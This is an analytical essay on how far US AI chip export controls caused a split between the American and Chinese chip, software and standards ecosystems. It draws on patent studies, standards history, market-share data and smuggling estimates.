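A Malaysian operator with both Nvidia and Huawei servers would need two sets of drivers and kernels even if the United States had never restricted chip exports, because each company wrote its software for its own products. The controls caused only the fragmentation that would not have occurred without them, and nobody can directly observe how much that is.

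Dates provide partial evidence of what the controls caused. A split that began before a control cannot have resulted from it, although the control may have widened it later. Researchers can also compare companies affected by the rules with similar companies that were not. These comparisons estimate the size of the effect, but so far they have mostly measured effects on patents and revenue, not standards.

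### Chinese standards before the controls

China's best-known attempt to impose a separate standard, the WAPI security protocol for Wi-Fi, came 16 years before the Huawei listing. Foreign manufacturers could get the encryption method only by working with one of a few approved Chinese companies, some of which competed with them. Intel said in March 2004 that it would stop selling its wireless chips in China rather than comply, and China postponed the plan the next month. In 2009 China brought WAPI back in a milder form, when it began approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Phone makers included both, and the phones still worked on ordinary Wi-Fi networks.

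China wanted its own standards long before anyone restricted AI chips. But WAPI became an extra feature and did not cause a split, and mobile networks later moved towards shared standards. In 2009 the government assigned TD-SCDMA, a largely Chinese 3G standard, to China Mobile, the country's biggest operator, while its two rivals used foreign standards. Chinese engineers then got their preferred method into the common 4G standard, and 5G has had a single global standard from the start. China's national standardisation plan of October 2021 set a target of adopting at least 85 per cent of international standards by 2025.

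*Global rivalry over leadership in ICT standardization* notes that governments have long used standards as industrial policy. China's interests changed as its companies grew. A separate standard could spare them royalties when they owned few patents. After Huawei became one of the main contributors to mobile standards, it earned money from shared standards.

Huawei has been on the Entity List for seven years, and mobile standards have not split. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) predicts that 6G will keep one main technical standard, with regional differences in spectrum, security and data rules. This is decent evidence that restricting a leading company does not by itself break up a standard. But mobile operators need a shared standard so that phones work abroad, and AI chips have no equivalent requirement.

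### Self-reliance, purchase limits and ordinary rivalry

China's ambition to make its own chips also predates the controls, but it did not always mean doing without foreign help. In 2000 a senior official, Hu Qili, argued that the country could not build a chip industry in isolation, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. By one estimate, the number of policies for extracting foreign technology, such as joint-venture requirements, rose from 53 to 339 in the decade after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The government set up its main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, in September 2014.

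American restrictions strengthened China's push for chip self-sufficiency well before 2022. CSIS describes the measures against the telecom company ZTE in April 2018 and Huawei in 2019 as a landmark for Chinese national security officials, though self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy. Huawei announced its rival platform, the Ascend chips and CANN, in October 2018. By then it had seen what American restrictions could do to a competitor, but it was not restricted itself until seven months later.

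ITIF (2025) points out that TSMC was making the Ascend 910 in Taiwan in 2019. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be selling an AI chip with its own software, and the chip would probably be better because TSMC could have kept making it.

Beijing's purchase limits, which began with the H20 in August 2025, are a rival explanation for much of the fragmentation since then. Because domestic chips use more power, China also offered energy subsidies of up to 50 per cent to companies that bought them, according to *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. By 2026 Chinese companies needed their government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Either government could then block a sale, so the absence of a sale does not show which one was responsible.

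China's limits on buying American chips are hard to treat as independent of the American export controls. Until 2022 China let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips without any general restriction. It began to discourage purchases only after the United States had cut off the best models, allowed weaker ones and debated tracking them. But by 2025 Huawei also had alternatives to sell, and China might have started to favour them then even without the American controls.

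Commercial rivalry would have kept AI chips incompatible even without government intervention. Nvidia never made CUDA or NVLink an open standard, and Google and Amazon have designed AI chips with their own compilers even though no export rule stops them from buying Nvidia chips. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had similar commercial reasons to design their own chips. The controls mainly increased the number of developers who had to use those chips.

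### What happened to listed companies

Many studies of the Entity List use a method called difference-in-differences. For example, two similar companies might each file 100 patents a year before one of them is listed. If the listed company later files 110 and the other 122, the estimated effect of the listing is a fall of about 10 per cent (110 ÷ 122 ≈ 0.90), even though the listed company's count went up. The estimate relies on the assumption that both companies' filings would have grown at the same rate without the listing.

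*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found an effect of about this size. The researchers matched 182 listed Chinese firms from a worldwide patent database with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. After listing, firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than the comparison group, or 14.0 per cent fewer after an adjustment for quality based on later citations. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline, while the others filed more patents than before.

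Listed firms also worked less with American inventors and, to a smaller extent, European ones, and more with inventors from advanced Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The shift matters for standards because joint invention and committee work both require engineers to explain unpublished ideas to people from other companies. However, the main estimates cover firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019, before it controlled AI chips. Firms under sanctions may also keep more inventions secret, which would look like a fall in innovation.

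*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare companies that BIS had listed with similar ones it had not listed, or had not listed yet. Listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so most of the companies survived.

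These effects are very large, but the sample is narrow, because only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had usable accounts. The researchers also couldn't see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new affiliate, which would make it appear to shrink even though the business continued under another name. The average is also a poor guide to Huawei, which has done more than any other company to build a rival platform. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) reports that Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market has grown since early 2018, when it was 29 per cent.

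Studies have reached conflicting results on how listing affects companies' innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which listing raised research spending, patents or innovation performance, the opposite of the World Bank result. Differences between the samples might explain the conflict, because the World Bank paper also found a rise among firms without American collaborators.

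When the US government restricted a Chinese company, the company's American suppliers also stopped exporting to other Chinese customers, according to work by Crosignani and others (2025), cited by Albertson and colleagues. Chinese companies made up for the loss with new suppliers in China and third countries. Over-compliance therefore seems to extend to ordinary trade, and it pushes even unlisted companies away from American products.

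American applicants may also be patenting fewer inventions in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technical fields covered by American restrictions with fields that were not. In the restricted fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent relative to the unrestricted ones, while applications from other countries did not fall significantly. But a company has little reason to patent a product in China if it can no longer sell it there, so the fall may reflect lost sales as much as lost exchange of knowledge.

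### Standards meetings, open code and research

Few studies measure standards work directly. In *Who steps into the void?*, Chen followed proposals from 67 third-party companies at 535 meetings of 3GPP, the mobile standards partnership, during the sanctions on Huawei. Companies gained influence if they had the technology to replace one of the separated sides, or had links to both and could pass information between them. Chen compared the third parties with one another, so the study shows who gained from the disruption but not whether the standard suffered.

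Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021) reported American companies' account of the damage. BIS's 2024 account closely follows theirs, so the two hardly count as separate evidence.

No published study appears to have measured how the controls affected AI chip standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that the controls could contribute to separate and incompatible systems, but this is a policy argument, not a measurement. A proper test would need attendance lists and proposals from before and after each rule, from groups such as the IEEE committee on short number formats. It would also need a comparison with similar committees that had no listed members.

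The best evidence on benchmarks comes from supercomputers. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A likely reason, given in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is that Chinese announcements had often led the United States to list the organisations involved. This explanation rests on timing and motive, with no comparison group, but it makes secrecy a more believable reason for Chinese chipmakers' absence from MLPerf.

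Open-source activity is better recorded. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied ("forked") projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. Three were export rules, and the fourth was the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks.

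The main weakness is that the researchers inferred the country from the hour of the day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub records time in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours probably include the European working day and the morning in New York. They also cover 18 hours out of 24, so an equal rise at every hour would still have given the Chinese series three times the American gain. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and that release alone could have raised interest in Chinese projects.

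Even if the effect is real, it is not clear evidence of fragmentation. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers widely copied American open models, and that researchers in the two countries mentioned Chinese models at similar rates. Developers under pressure from the controls may have turned to software that both countries share. But Chinese models were nearly absent from American patents, which suggests that company lawyers are more cautious than researchers.

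Research ties between the United States and China weakened before the chip controls. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that joint papers by American and Chinese researchers began to fall in 2019, and fell more than those between China and the European Union. Because of that difference, the pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But the FBI was investigating researchers with Chinese links during the same years and visas were harder to get, so the study cannot isolate the effect of export controls. In AI safety, though, China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

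Chinese inventors were also relying more on Chinese science by then. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with 38 million earlier papers. Papers from China accounted for 1 per cent of the matches in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China's share overtook the American share in 2021, the year before the chip controls.

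The trend is gradual, which is evidence against a sudden effect from any one rule. But the study has no comparison group, and a country that publishes more papers gains share almost automatically. A matching phrase also doesn't prove that the inventor used the paper. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds a less dramatic change, with citations between the two countries' AI patents showing continued dependence rather than decoupling. Its data end in 2023, and patents granted by then mostly describe work from before the chip rules.

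### Nvidia's share and the chips that still arrive

Nvidia remains the largest single supplier of AI chips in China. The research firm IDC found that it had 34% of shipments to data centres there in the first half of 2026, and Huawei had 28%. These two shares come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), and the smaller ones come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The published figures include unit numbers only for Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's 678,000 chips imply a total of about 2 million (678,000 ÷ 0.34), and the other suppliers' unit numbers are estimates based on that total and their shares.

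| Maker | Share | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | About 380,000 |

Nvidia's shipments were down 44 per cent from a year earlier, which implies that it shipped about 1.2 million chips in the earlier half-year. Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 in that half-year. Over the two half-years together, Nvidia shipped about twice as many chips as Huawei. Developers write for the machines they already have as well as for new ones, so CUDA's position is stronger than Nvidia's latest share suggests. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models after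 Chinese chips had passed half the market.

No single Chinese platform has taken Nvidia's place. IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers, and none except Huawei has a market share above 7 per cent. A developer who leaves CUDA may have to support several domestic chips that use different software, so the controls have probably added to fragmentation inside China too.

The research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia and AMD together to fall to 10 per cent of the Chinese market for 2026, as MPAK reported in *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (2026). That forecast is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing after June, the market would have to be 2.4 times as large in the second half as in the first for a 34 per cent first-half share to fall to 10 per cent for the year. TrendForce may be counting something else, such as servers or revenue.

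The share figures also don't show how much of Nvidia's retreat the controls caused. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes the retreat to both geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Restricted chips add to Nvidia's presence in China. Nanos and colleagues estimate them at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would equal about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or fewer chips if many are newer models that use more power. At the rate IDC recorded, Nvidia would take about ten months to ship 1.1 million chips to China. The two counts may overlap, because IDC does not say whether its figure includes the B200 and B300, which Nvidia cannot lawfully sell there.

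Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments for 2026 in public trade statistics alone. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips. They believe even more reach China as re-exports from the United States, but give no public figure. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Court cases confirm that servers are smuggled into China, but they don't establish the scale. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

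The November 2026 rule on rented computing is the nearest thing to an experiment on how this access affects buyers. Nvidia had already begun to limit foreign cloud companies' Chinese business, reportedly telling them to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). Two weeks after the rule appeared, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne, citing Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026).

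Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips, and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. But the sources linked the change to an American rule, not a Chinese one, and it followed the rule almost immediately. The account also suggests that three of China's largest technology companies would have spent more on Nvidia chips if they could.

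### Whether the controls sped up a rival or held it back

China already wanted its own chips before 2022, but that does not establish how much the controls added to its drive to make them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that they clearly accelerated it. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out government effort in response. On this view, the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

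FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues instead that they held back an industry China was building anyway, leaving it with weaker chips that need more power and space to do the same work. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* is more cautious, and says that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

| View | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
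| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration | Tighter US rules move buyers to Chinese chips | Held after the November rule |
| Acceleration | Buyers stay with Chinese chips when US rules loosen | Few ordered the H200, but Beijing had discouraged it |
| Acceleration | Chinese chips win users abroad | Little sign so far, and BIS has warned against using Ascend |
| Restraint | Chinese chips remain scarce | Held, with demand above what factories can supply |
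| Restraint | Buyers choose Nvidia when they can get it | Mostly held, as smuggling and rental show |
| Restraint | Chinese AI models fall behind | Mixed, with delays at start-ups but strong models from DeepSeek |

The H200 should have been the best test of the controls' effect, because the United States loosened its restrictions on the chip when Huawei was already selling an alternative. If Beijing had not intervened, orders would have shown whether Chinese developers still preferred CUDA.

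Both views have had some success because the American controls include two policies that work against each other. Limits on selling AI chips increase demand for Huawei's. Limits on chipmaking equipment, and on what foreign factories may make for Chinese designers, reduce the number that Huawei and its competitors can supply. Roughly,

domestic chips sold = the smaller of what buyers want and what factories can make

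Suppose Chinese buyers want 4 million AI chips a year, and would buy 1 million of them from Chinese companies if Nvidia's were freely available. Chinese companies can supply 2 million. A complete ban on Nvidia raises demand for domestic chips to 4 million, but sales rise only to 2 million, and buyers go without the other 2 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a sales ban can both enlarge the rival platform and slow Chinese AI.

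Chip supply seems to have limited Chinese AI developers in late 2026. AsiaOne reports that Chinese chip production could not keep up with demand, and that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule. Total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies was likely to slow. The start-up Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. In 2027 the rule may therefore deprive Chinese developers of more computing power than it adds to Huawei's sales.

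The balance could change if the extra demand pays for new factories. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. The FDD's argument would then apply for only some years, after which Chinese developers could leave Nvidia altogether.

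Factory capacity does not limit software in the same way. Once DeepSeek publishes a kernel for the Ascend chip, every Ascend owner can use it at no extra cost, so a fairly small number of chips can support a full set of rival tools. The acceleration view is therefore more convincing for chip software and number formats than for the chips themselves.
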